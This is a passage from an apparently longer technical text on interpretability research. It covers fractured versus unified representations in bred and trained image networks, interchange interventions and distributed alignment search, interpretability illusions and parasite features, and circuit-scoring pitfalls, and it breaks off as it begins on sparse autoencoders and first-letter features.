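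Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found ones that drew skulls, butterflies and apples without having a set target. The skull's ancestors became left–right symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them looked like a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth also came before the skull.

NEAT's networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues converted each one into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation, adding neurons that only pass a value on to the next layer. They then gave a copy of this network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the colours of all 256 × 256 pixels. The two networks in a pair thus have the same layers and activation functions and draw almost the same picture, but with different weights.

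### Fractured and unified representations

A simplified example shows how the inner workings can differ. Take one row of pixels through a face with two white eyes, and let g(t) be 1 when t is between −0.1 and 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Two formulas for the brightness are

unified: g(|x| − 0.5)

fractured: g(x − 0.5) + g(x + 0.5)

Both formulas draw eyes centred at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and they produce the same value at every pixel. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the unified formula moves both eyes outward. In the fractured formula, changing the 0.5 in the first term moves only the right eye, because each eye has its own number.

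Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits the information about one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. They call it entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. For example, if one neuron's image contains the eyes plus the mouth and another's contains the eyes minus the mouth, changing either neuron's outgoing weight changes both features. A fractured entangled representation has both faults. In a unified factored representation, each concept occurs once and independent concepts stay separate. Kumar and colleagues treat this as an ideal that the bred networks approach.

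### Neuron images and weight sweeps

In the bred skull network, most neuron images are symmetric from the early layers on. Different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, which the other neurons repeat. In the trained skull network, symmetry doesn't appear clearly until the output layer. The neurons before it have fine, irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

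The other test is a weight sweep, in which a researcher gradually changes one weight, keeps the others fixed, and redraws the picture. This test intervenes on the network's weights instead of its activations.

| Picture | Sweeps of the bred network | Sweeps of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes one eye wink | Meaningless distortions |
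| Butterfly | Recognisable changes that keep the wings symmetric | Changes that often break the symmetry |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | Changing the apple's size also changes its stem |

Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also released the complete set of sweeps. The sweeps are better evidence that a network's organisation matters to its output than the neuron images are. In them, changing the bred network slightly can produce a different plausible skull, whereas changing the trained network mostly damages the only skull it can draw.

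As earlier sections showed, a network can have orderly directions even when its individual neurons look disorderly. The eyes and mouth in the example above are entangled in this way, since increasing both outgoing weights by the same amount changes only the eyes. Kumar and colleagues therefore replotted the trained skull network along its principal components. The result looked slightly more organised, but still much less so than the bred network. They also swept groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The bred network still produced meaningful variations, while the trained one still produced distortions.

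The random sweeps make a hidden orderly basis less likely, but they can't rule one out. In the fractured formula, moving the two offsets apart by equal amounts would move both eyes symmetrically, but a sweep in a random direction will rarely change the offsets in that way.

### Is the comparison fair?

The unusual mixture of activation functions doesn't explain the disorder. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU, and the neuron images in those networks contained skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out by the final layer. The networks with mixed functions also had Gaussian neurons available, so they could have built the picture symmetrically.

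A more serious problem is that each network learns only one picture. The training data include every pixel, so the network never has to fill in a missing half, and using the symmetry does not lower its error. The mouth's height never varies in the data either. It is a natural variable only in the sense that people can imagine the same skull with a wider mouth, so it is not surprising that no weight in the trained network controls it. Kumar and colleagues reply that the bred network also has no data in which the mouth varies, yet one of its weights controls the mouth. They also point out that the picture represents a network's behaviour on all inputs, so it is analogous to everything a language model can do rather than to one of its answers.

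They suggest training one network on two, four or eight skulls, and eventually on trillions, to see whether it starts to represent symmetry once. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) made single-picture networks more regular by removing near-duplicate neurons. The same procedure failed in a small test where one network had to draw three pictures. That result is discouraging, but three pictures may be too few for shared structure to be worthwhile.

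Human selection also complicates the comparison. People like symmetric pictures and recognisable objects, so their choices gave the bred networks help that the trained ones didn't get. Breeding also favours networks that do well on weight sweeps, because NEAT creates offspring partly by changing weights. A network that is easily ruined by such changes will have few attractive offspring for visitors to choose. Gradient descent applied no comparable pressure. The bred networks show that a well-organised solution exists within the same layout, but they aren't a neutral standard for what training should find.

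Kumar and colleagues think the open-ended search partly explains the tidy organisation. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who ran NEAT with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human choices. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that NEAT alone doesn't produce the tidy organisation. But the experiment removed human choice and added a fixed target at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

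Earle and colleagues changed only who chose the pictures, replacing people with vision-language models (AI models that take both images and text). The models' collections looked less diverse and less refined than the human one. One human-bred car had a face, an eye and a frog among its ancestors, while a car bred by the models descended from a bird, a car seat and a dashboard. The study compared the pictures and their family trees, not the neurons, so it doesn't show whether the networks the models chose were also unified.

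### From skulls to language models

The experiments show only that networks can draw the same picture with very different internal organisation, and that ordinary gradient descent produced the disorderly kind in these cases. Kumar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that gradient descent always does so. They conjecture that large models have the same problem and that it limits the models' generalisation, creativity and ability to keep learning.

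Kumar and colleagues support the claim with examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. The model may have had separate procedures for adding office supplies and animals. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues say the procedures may have merged, or more training may have hidden the split. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but failed to add one to an ape's.

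Such mistakes are weak evidence about internal organisation. An image generator might have one general procedure for adding a thumb but draw ape hands too poorly to apply it. Conversely, the trained skull network makes no visible mistakes. Only internal experiments can distinguish these cases. At least one such experiment favours a unified representation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. A large model may therefore be fractured for some concepts and unified for others.

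### Putting a number on fracture

Kumar and colleagues judged regularity by eye. Do and colleagues proposed an automatic version of the weight sweep. They add a small amount of noise to one non-zero weight at a time and ask a vision-language model whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is

(number of weights for which the answer is yes) / (number of non-zero weights)

They used it to test whether gradient descent can produce better-organised networks with different wiring. Their pruning method compares the neuron images within each layer, removes one neuron when two images are very similar, and trains the network further before the next round. In one example, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neuron images were noticeably more symmetric. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while those pruned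 by the new method scored above 0 on all three. The score also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each picture and falling quickly on either side.

These results weaken the case that gradient descent itself causes the irregularity, since the same kind of training produced partly regular networks when the wiring and depth were right. The method also worked on some pictures from outside Picbreeder, though less well on scenes with varied backgrounds.

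However, the score mainly measures robustness. A weight that has no effect on the picture passes the test as well as one that neatly controls the mouth. Moving one eye of the fractured face slightly would probably pass too, because the result would still be a face. The score also depends on the amount of noise and on the model used to judge the pictures.

In a separate simulation, Do and colleagues used variables they knew in advance. The input was a list of zeros and ones that determined which striped patterns to add together. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they squared its correlation with each input variable, then divided the largest square by the sum of the squares. This ratio, the neuron's selectivity, is 1 if the neuron correlates with only one variable. With three variables, small networks separated them most often when each layer had six neurons, and less often as the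 layers became wider. Selectivity is a more direct test of a match than the picture score, but this simulation is an easy case because the network receives the variables already separated.

Another proposal, in a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu, applies image measures such as total variation to neuron images. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for the fine, irregular patterns in trained networks. But a low value doesn't guarantee a unified representation. Along the row of pixels through the eyes, the fractured formula is smoother by this measure than the unified one. Each neuron in the fractured formula rises from 0 to 1 and falls again once, for a total variation of 2. The unified formula needs one neuron for |x|, also with a total variation of 2, and one that draws both eyes, with a total variation of 4.

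For left–right symmetry, a more specific measure follows from splitting a layer's activations h(x, y) into a part that is the same on both sides and a part that changes sign:

h_odd(x, y) = (h(x, y) − h(−x, y)) / 2

The share of the layer's variance that distinguishes left from right is then E|h_odd|² / E|h − E[h]|². Rotating the layer doesn't change this share, so we don't have to choose coordinates. The share wouldn't be exactly zero even in the bred skull network, because the skull is slightly asymmetric and some neurons may pass x itself forward. It also measures only one regularity, not whether the eyes and mouth are separate.

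### Rewarding regular activations

A team that included two of the researchers behind the original comparison later tried to make gradient descent produce more regular networks. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a main network together with a small autoencoder that they call a unified factored organizer. The autoencoder compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. The main network then minimises

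task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure and increases from zero early in training. Each neuron's activations are first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the network can't reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activations smaller.

One version compresses each neuron's activations across all inputs, so for these pictures it reduces each neuron image to two numbers. The other compresses the activations of a whole layer for one input at a time. In both, the autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it could learn to reconstruct the irregular ones too, and training would then push the main network less strongly to change them.

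On the butterfly, both versions produced visibly more symmetric neuron images than ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and some networks drew the butterfly poorly. Even the successful ones were slightly less accurate on its small body. The version that compressed neuron images also produced many near-copies of the same pattern, so its representation was still redundant. Ordinary training also produced a few symmetric neurons, and Sheppard and colleagues hope the autoencoder can detect and amplify them.

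They also trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a standard test of grokking (delayed generalisation). The network learned from half of the 9,312 possible problems. They counted the training steps until it answered at least 99% of the other half correctly, and ran each experiment with eight random seeds. The median was 98,000 steps with weight decay alone. The table gives the medians when an autoencoder was added.

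| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed part | Learns from everything | Random, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | only 1 of 8 runs generalised |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

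The best median is 12.25 times lower than with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the same version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, but two of the eight runs didn't generalise within the 4-million-step limit.

These are large effects, and the controls show that training the autoencoder selectively helps. But an untrained, random autoencoder still cut the steps to about a third in one version, so some of the benefit comes from pushing the activations toward a few dimensions, whether or not the autoencoder has learned their regularities. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the autoencoder settings by trial and error but kept weight decay at one value. Each step takes more computation with a second network to train, so the saving in time would be smaller than the saving in steps.

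Faster generalisation doesn't show that the transformer found different or more natural variables. The likely candidates for this task are angles on a circle. Discrete logarithms turn division into subtraction, so a network could divide by subtracting these angles. The experiment measured steps, accuracy and reconstruction error, none of which shows whether a network uses the angles. The networks with and without an autoencoder may have learned the same variables, only sooner with the autoencoder. Applying a Fourier transform to both networks, with the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm, would test this.

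Compressibility also leaves much of the choice of coordinates open. An autoencoder that can compress a layer can compress a rotated copy about as well, because its first step can undo the rotation. The version that compresses whole layers therefore does little to favour storing eyes and mouth separately over storing their sum and difference. The version applied to one neuron at a time favours simple neuron images, but a simple pattern need not correspond to a part a person would name. This version also needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is practical for 9,312 division problems but not for sentences.

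## Testing grammar and addition variables by intervention

Neuron images are impractical for a language model, so researchers usually guess which variable the model computes, then test the guess by intervention. Causal abstraction makes this test precise. The researcher writes the guess as a short algorithm and checks whether changing a variable inside the network affects the output in the same way as changing it in the algorithm.

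### Swapping the carry

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate the test with addition on paper:

1. Add the ones digits and write down the last digit of the result.
2. Set the carry to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Add the tens digits and the carry, and write the result in front of the ones digit.

For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the last digit is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.

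Suppose we replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, and leave everything else alone. The tens digit becomes 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, and the algorithm outputs 81. This is called an interchange intervention. The input being processed (27 + 64) is the base, and the input that supplies the new value (18 + 11) is the source.

To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the model on both sums, copies the activations thought to encode the carry from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. An answer of 81 supports the hypothesis. An answer of 91 means the copied activations had no effect, and 29 means they encoded the source's whole answer instead of only the carry.

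The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the model's output matches the algorithm's. A perfect score means the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every swap tested. This is a stronger requirement than a successful probe, because the variable must both depend on the input and affect the output as the algorithm specifies.

### Learning which direction to swap

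The carry may be spread over many neurons, so copying one neuron at a time could miss it. Distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation of a layer's activations that is meant to expose the variable as one coordinate, or a few. The researcher chooses a layer and a position in the text, then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Rotate the activations from the base run and the source run.
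2. Replace the first rotated coordinate of the base with that of the source.
3. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If v is the direction of the swapped coordinate, with length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h_base + (v · (h_source − h_base)) v

Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8), the base activations are (1, 0) and the source activations are (1, 2). Along v, the base has a value of 0.6 and the source has a value of 2.2. The difference is 1.6, so the swap adds 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activations, which gives (1.96, 1.28). The value along v is now 2.2, and the value at right angles to v is still 0.8.

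The rotation is the simplest common alignment map, an invertible transformation that is supposed to turn activations into meaningful variables. Feucht and colleagues point out that principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, like distributed alignment search, compute each feature's value by projecting the activations onto a line. Of the three, only distributed alignment search chooses the line by its effect on the output.

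A successful swap is therefore less surprising than it was for Othello-GPT, where the directions used to edit the board came from probes trained only to identify squares. Here, training directly selects for directions that produce the desired output, whether or not the network normally uses them.

### An illusion in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a tiny network that shows what can go wrong. It receives a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

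0 × (neuron 1) + 2 × (neuron 2) + 1 × (neuron 3) = x

Neuron 3 passes on the input, x. Neuron 1 also contains x, but its outgoing weight is zero. Neuron 2 is always zero, although it would affect the output if something activated it.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying neuron 3 gives the activations (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses the difference in neuron 1 to activate neuron 2, which no ordinary input does. Judged by the output, this direction represents x as well as neuron 3 does.

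Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. After a sentence such as "Anna and Tom left the office, and Tom handed the keys to", the model usually predicts "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little to this. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model give the wrong name the higher probability.

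They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, disappeared. At 100%, the average preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

| Part of layer 8 copied from the source | Preference lost | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
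| Everything passed to the next layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in what is passed on | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part consists of combinations of neurons that the next set of weights cancels out. At least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect, because the layer converts 3,072 neurons into only 768 numbers. Removing this part weakened the learned direction in the neurons far more than the one in the numbers passed on. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the neurons was an illusion and that the other did encode the position of the names.

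### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that a good direction can overlap with a disconnected one. Activations vary with the inputs, and this variation can include directions that later weights ignore. Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to neuron 3, which passes on the input in the tiny network, and found that it kept only 20% of its effect, so by that standard even this neuron would be an illusion.

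The figure of 20% arises because removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues did not scale it back to length 1. With rescaling, neuron 3 and the supposedly illusory direction both keep their full effect. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%, more than neuron 3. The removal test therefore can't separate the two in this network, with or without rescaling.

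Makelov and colleagues noted that rotating the three activations can swap the roles of the two directions. They argued that this is harder in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The learned direction in the neurons changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets about 92% right without intervention, so they saw the result as a failed search rather than an illusion. They pointed out that log-odds can exaggerate small changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

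Both sides agree that the numbers passed on after layer 8 encode the position of the names. Wu and colleagues found that this information comes from many attention heads together. Intervening on a direction learned within any single head in that layer changed no answers.

The disagreement over the neurons is partly about terminology, since Wu and colleagues regard such directions as discoveries about the network. Their reply shows that a feature can't be rejected just because it overlaps with a disconnected direction. But copying all the neurons did not reduce the preference at all, while copying one direction among them removed almost half of it. The full copy is the better guide to what those neurons normally contribute.

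In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned one direction for a single pair of facts and used it to change which fact GPT-2 XL recalled. Wu and colleagues rightly objected that such a direction may just copy the source's answer. Its effect would then match the algorithm "return the answer to the other question", which is not an interesting account of how the model recalls facts. Training on many pairs and testing on new ones helps rule this out.

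### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in "onion" representations, which are clearly nonlinear. The obvious remedy is a more flexible alignment map, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unlimited flexibility makes the test meaningless. Any algorithm that solves a task can then match any network that solves it, provided that

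- the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as texts do
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second condition means that the activations identify the input completely, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For the base input 27 + 64 and a carry of 0, the map only has to return activations that make the network answer 81, and the third condition guarantees that these exist. The map can therefore supply the carry even if the network never computes it.

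The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used reversible neural networks as maps and the task of predicting the name that occurs once. They tested four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The nonlinear maps found the proposed variable in all four, even though only the two largest could do the task. On untrained copies with random weights, the maps reached 100% accuracy. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover these networks, and the problem is wider than the proof shows.

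The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including at random initialization, whereas the scores of rotations rose roughly with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network that receives two pairs of items and outputs "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the variables for the two comparisons were much harder to manipulate in the third layer than in earlier ones. This difference seemed to show where the network used the variables, but it disappeared with nonlinear maps.

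Learned maps have limits. In another test, a map had low accuracy on sentences containing names that were not in its training data. This suggests that it had memorised names instead of finding a general variable, so new names make a much better test than new sentences with names it was trained on. One proposed algorithm for the four-item task also stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small to fit it.

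These findings create what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss a real variable, flexible maps may seem to reveal one that isn't there, and no principle determines how flexible a map should be. It is unclear how often this matters for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for nonlinear encoding stronger, and recommend linear maps only when there is some reason to expect a linear variable.

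### When gender controls the verb

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. English verbs agree with their subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Sutter and colleagues invented a false rule in which gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule, so no variable in such a model should implement it.

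A layer with two neurons shows how a search can find one anyway. Let the gender neuron be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let later layers ignore it when choosing a verb. Let the number neuron be negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The activations are then

- the man: (−1, −1), followed by "is"
- the woman: (1, −1), also followed by "is".

Suppose an alignment map takes the difference in gender between source and base and adds it to both neurons. With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference is 2, so the activations become (1, 1) and the model outputs "are". With another man as source, the difference is 0 and the verb stays singular. These results seem to reveal a variable that implements the false rule, but only because the map connects two neurons that the network uses separately.

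Such a variable is a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, with a steering direction, which changes the output, although the two are causally unrelated in the network's own computation. The illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is a special case in which one direction is disconnected from the output and the other is normally inactive. A parasite feature doesn't have to meet either condition. A language model does use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose a verb, so Wu and colleagues' defence of disconnected directions doesn't cover this case.

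### Conditions for a parasite

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite for a yes-or-no feature under three conditions:

1. Some direction separates the inputs with the feature from those without it, leaving a clear gap.
2. Moving the activations far enough along some other direction sets the output one way or the other.
3. The gap between the two groups is large enough compared with the variation inside each group.

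The third condition is needed because the map multiplies every difference along the separating direction. The multiplier must be large enough for the gap between the groups to push any input across the output boundary, but small enough that the difference between two men cannot. In the example, the groups are 2 apart and the activations are 1 away from the boundary, so the multiplier must exceed 0.5. If two men could differ by up to 0.2, it would also have to stay below 5, and any value between 0.5 and 5 would work.

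None of the conditions requires the network to connect gender with verb number. They are also easy to satisfy, because training tends to produce directions that separate familiar categories.

Ordinary rotations are less vulnerable, because they must read and write along the same direction. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two neurons moves the man only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. If the gender neuron had values of −3 and 3, the same swap would move the man from (−3, −1) to (0, 2) and make the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires a wider gap between the groups.

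The experiments used maps with slightly more freedom than a rotation. Each map rotates the activations, then stretches or mixes two of the resulting coordinates, and the swap replaces one of those two. This was enough to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best such map multiplied the odds of the verb required by the false rule by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both reached about 12, so the usual restriction to rotations didn't prevent the problem there.

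### Does Llama use the carry?

The carry is a plausible variable, unlike the gender rule, which nobody would propose as an explanation. The algorithm for 27 + 64 comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods, and Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly over 99% of the time. Rotations had failed to find the carry in this model, but the slightly freer map succeeded. Interventions using that map at layer 20 could make the model give answers such as 81 for 27 + 64, which is the sum without the carried 1.

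Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the model used what they had found with the map. They removed the two-dimensional plane from the activations by setting its coordinates to zero, then ran the rest of the model.

| Change at layer 20 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Removing the learned plane | 98.8% |
| Removing a random plane (average of ten) | 99.12% |

If the model relied on this plane for the carry and had no substitute, accuracy should have fallen sharply. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that always assumed a carry of 0 would get about 45% of random sums wrong. Removing any part of a layer can cause some damage, so the random planes provide a baseline. Removing the learned plane did slightly more damage than removing most of the random ones, so it may contribute a little. Models can also compensate for a missing part,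 so this test alone can't prove that the plane is unused.

Sutter and colleagues also mapped the output over the plane by moving a randomly selected sum to each of a set of points across it and recording how the answer changed. For a real variable, inputs should already lie in the region that produces their own output. Subject number in Pythia-1B passed this test, with singular and plural subjects in the matching regions. Sums with and without a carry were well separated, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer changed by 10 only when the researchers moved the sums roughly at right angles to the direction separating the groups.

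This pattern also suggests a simple check, swapping both coordinates of the plane instead of one. In the two-neuron example, this moves the man to the woman's actual position, (1, −1), and the verb remains "is". The illusion depends on combining one input's gender coordinate with the other's number coordinate into a pair that no sentence produces.

In another control, Sutter and colleagues changed the algorithm, training new maps to make the difference in carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Changing a carry should not alter a sum by 3, for example, so the original success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama represents a carry. In a separate test, a map made the topic of a review control its sentiment, with "concert" pushing toward positive and "breakfast" toward negative, even when the adjectives expressed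 the opposite.

These checks make it unlikely that the learned plane is Llama's carry, but they don't show that the model has no carry. Llama could encode one nonlinearly or elsewhere, or it might not need one. The helix experiments suggest that it adds by rotating number circles, which can produce the right tens digit without carrying.

### Effects larger than the whole

Swapping along one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does. In the GPT-2 experiment, this happened even for the direction that both sides accept as genuine. Swapping along it removed 140.7% of the preference, while copying the full activation removed 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that the larger effect mostly comes from how the direction was trained, though researchers sometimes take it as a sign that a method has isolated the variable more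 cleanly.

They proved that if a researcher divides the activations into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping the parts add up approximately to the effect of swapping everything. In the three-neuron network, which is linear, the sum is exact. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and so does copying all three activations. The separate effects are

- neuron 3: +4
- the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2: +4
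- the direction at right angles to both of these: −4.

One part's effect can therefore exceed the total effect only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In this network, the most effective single direction raises the output by about 8.3, more than twice the effect of replacing the entire input. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect will favour that direction, even though neuron 3 alone explains how the network works.

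On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median score of distributed alignment search was two to three times that of copying the whole activation. To find the cause, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective. The usual objective rewards any increase in the probability of the source's answer, while theirs aimed for the change that the source input itself would produce. Their objective removed most of the excess just before the output across 14 models. Inside the network, the usual objective also produced effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

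Copying the whole activation is a good reference because it involves no training, but the copy has to include every position that carries the relevant information. In one movie-review example, the two inputs differed in both an adjective and a verb. Copying the activations at only one of these words moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the activations at the other word still came from the base input. A weak effect at one position can therefore mean that the information is spread across positions.

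The whole activation also usually contains more than the variable being tested. When testing for the carry, copying the whole activation at the end of the sum could transfer the source's answer of 29, which would give little evidence about whether a smaller part encodes the carry. The comparison is most informative when the two inputs differ only in the variable being tested, as in sentences with the same two names in opposite orders.

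### Known mechanisms can get lower scores

Interventions can also mislead researchers looking for a circuit, a set of components and connections thought to produce some behaviour. They usually test a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this score can be used to pick the better of two circuits of equal size, which they defined as the one that gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

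Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse of a pair scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of cases. This also happened when the researchers made the candidates by editing known circuits, so a poor search was not the only cause. Some edited circuits scored higher than a mechanism built into the test network, although they reproduced less of the network's behaviour.

The choice of replacement signals made a large difference. On a task where the model must give a later year, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues suggest that altered signals change the conditions in which the remaining components work, so a circuit suited to those conditions can score higher than the one the model normally uses. Restoring selected original signals corrected the ranking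 in 96 of 100 cases chosen for this test.

Their measure of which circuit is better is imperfect, because it also replaces signals from outside the circuit with ones from other prompts. It counts matching answers, while the main score compares full probability distributions, so we should expect some disagreement between them. But the published circuits for known mechanisms generally did well on this measure, with 97% to 100% agreement in the ten networks built for testing. So when the main score ranks clearly worse circuits higher, it is hard to dismiss the result as a difference between two equally good measures.

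### Stating what a swap assumes

An intervention shows that changing the activations in a certain way affects the output. To conclude that the network normally uses the proposed variable, a researcher must also assume, for example, that the swap did not activate an unused pathway and that the search found a genuine variable rather than an accident of training. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

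Lin and Liu examined ten papers on interpretability and found none with a section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but it is weak evidence. The two people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about what counted as a partial discussion. The first ten papers were chosen deliberately, so they can't show how common the omission is.

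The proposal doesn't depend on those counts. For the carry, a researcher could claim only that changing one coordinate of a learned plane makes Llama answer 81 instead of 91. The stronger claim that Llama adds by carrying would require assuming that this coordinate affects ordinary sums in the same way. The removal test and the output map cast doubt on that assumption, even though the swap works almost every time.

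## Finding first-letter features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers guessed both the carry and the gender rule before looking for them in a model. A sparse autoencoder produces candidate variables without such a guess. It learns a long list of directions from a layer's activations alone. Researchers then check which inputs activate each direction, hoping that each one corresponds to a single concept.

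Unlike most concepts in a language model, the first letter of a word has a known correct answer. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to check whether the directions found by sparse autoencoders track what they seem to track.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like the image autoencoders described earlier, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The difference is that its code is longer than its input and consists almost entirely of zeros. For a layer's activations h, it computes

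z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one dictionary entry, and each column of W_dec is that entry's direction, usually fixed at length 1. Apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of the active entries' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ, which pushes most activations to zero. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK autoencoders keep an average of k activations per input across a batch.

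The reason for using a sparse autoencoder is that a layer may hold many features in superposition, with only a few present at a time. If so, the description with the fewest active parts might be the one the network uses. But the training objective doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers have to test separately whether the learned features match them.

### Looking for "starts with S"

Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using published sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 dictionary entries. Their prompts gave the first letters of some words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and asked for the first letter of another, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at the last word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. For each letter, they then picked the dictionary entry whose encoder weights were most similar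 to the probe's weights.

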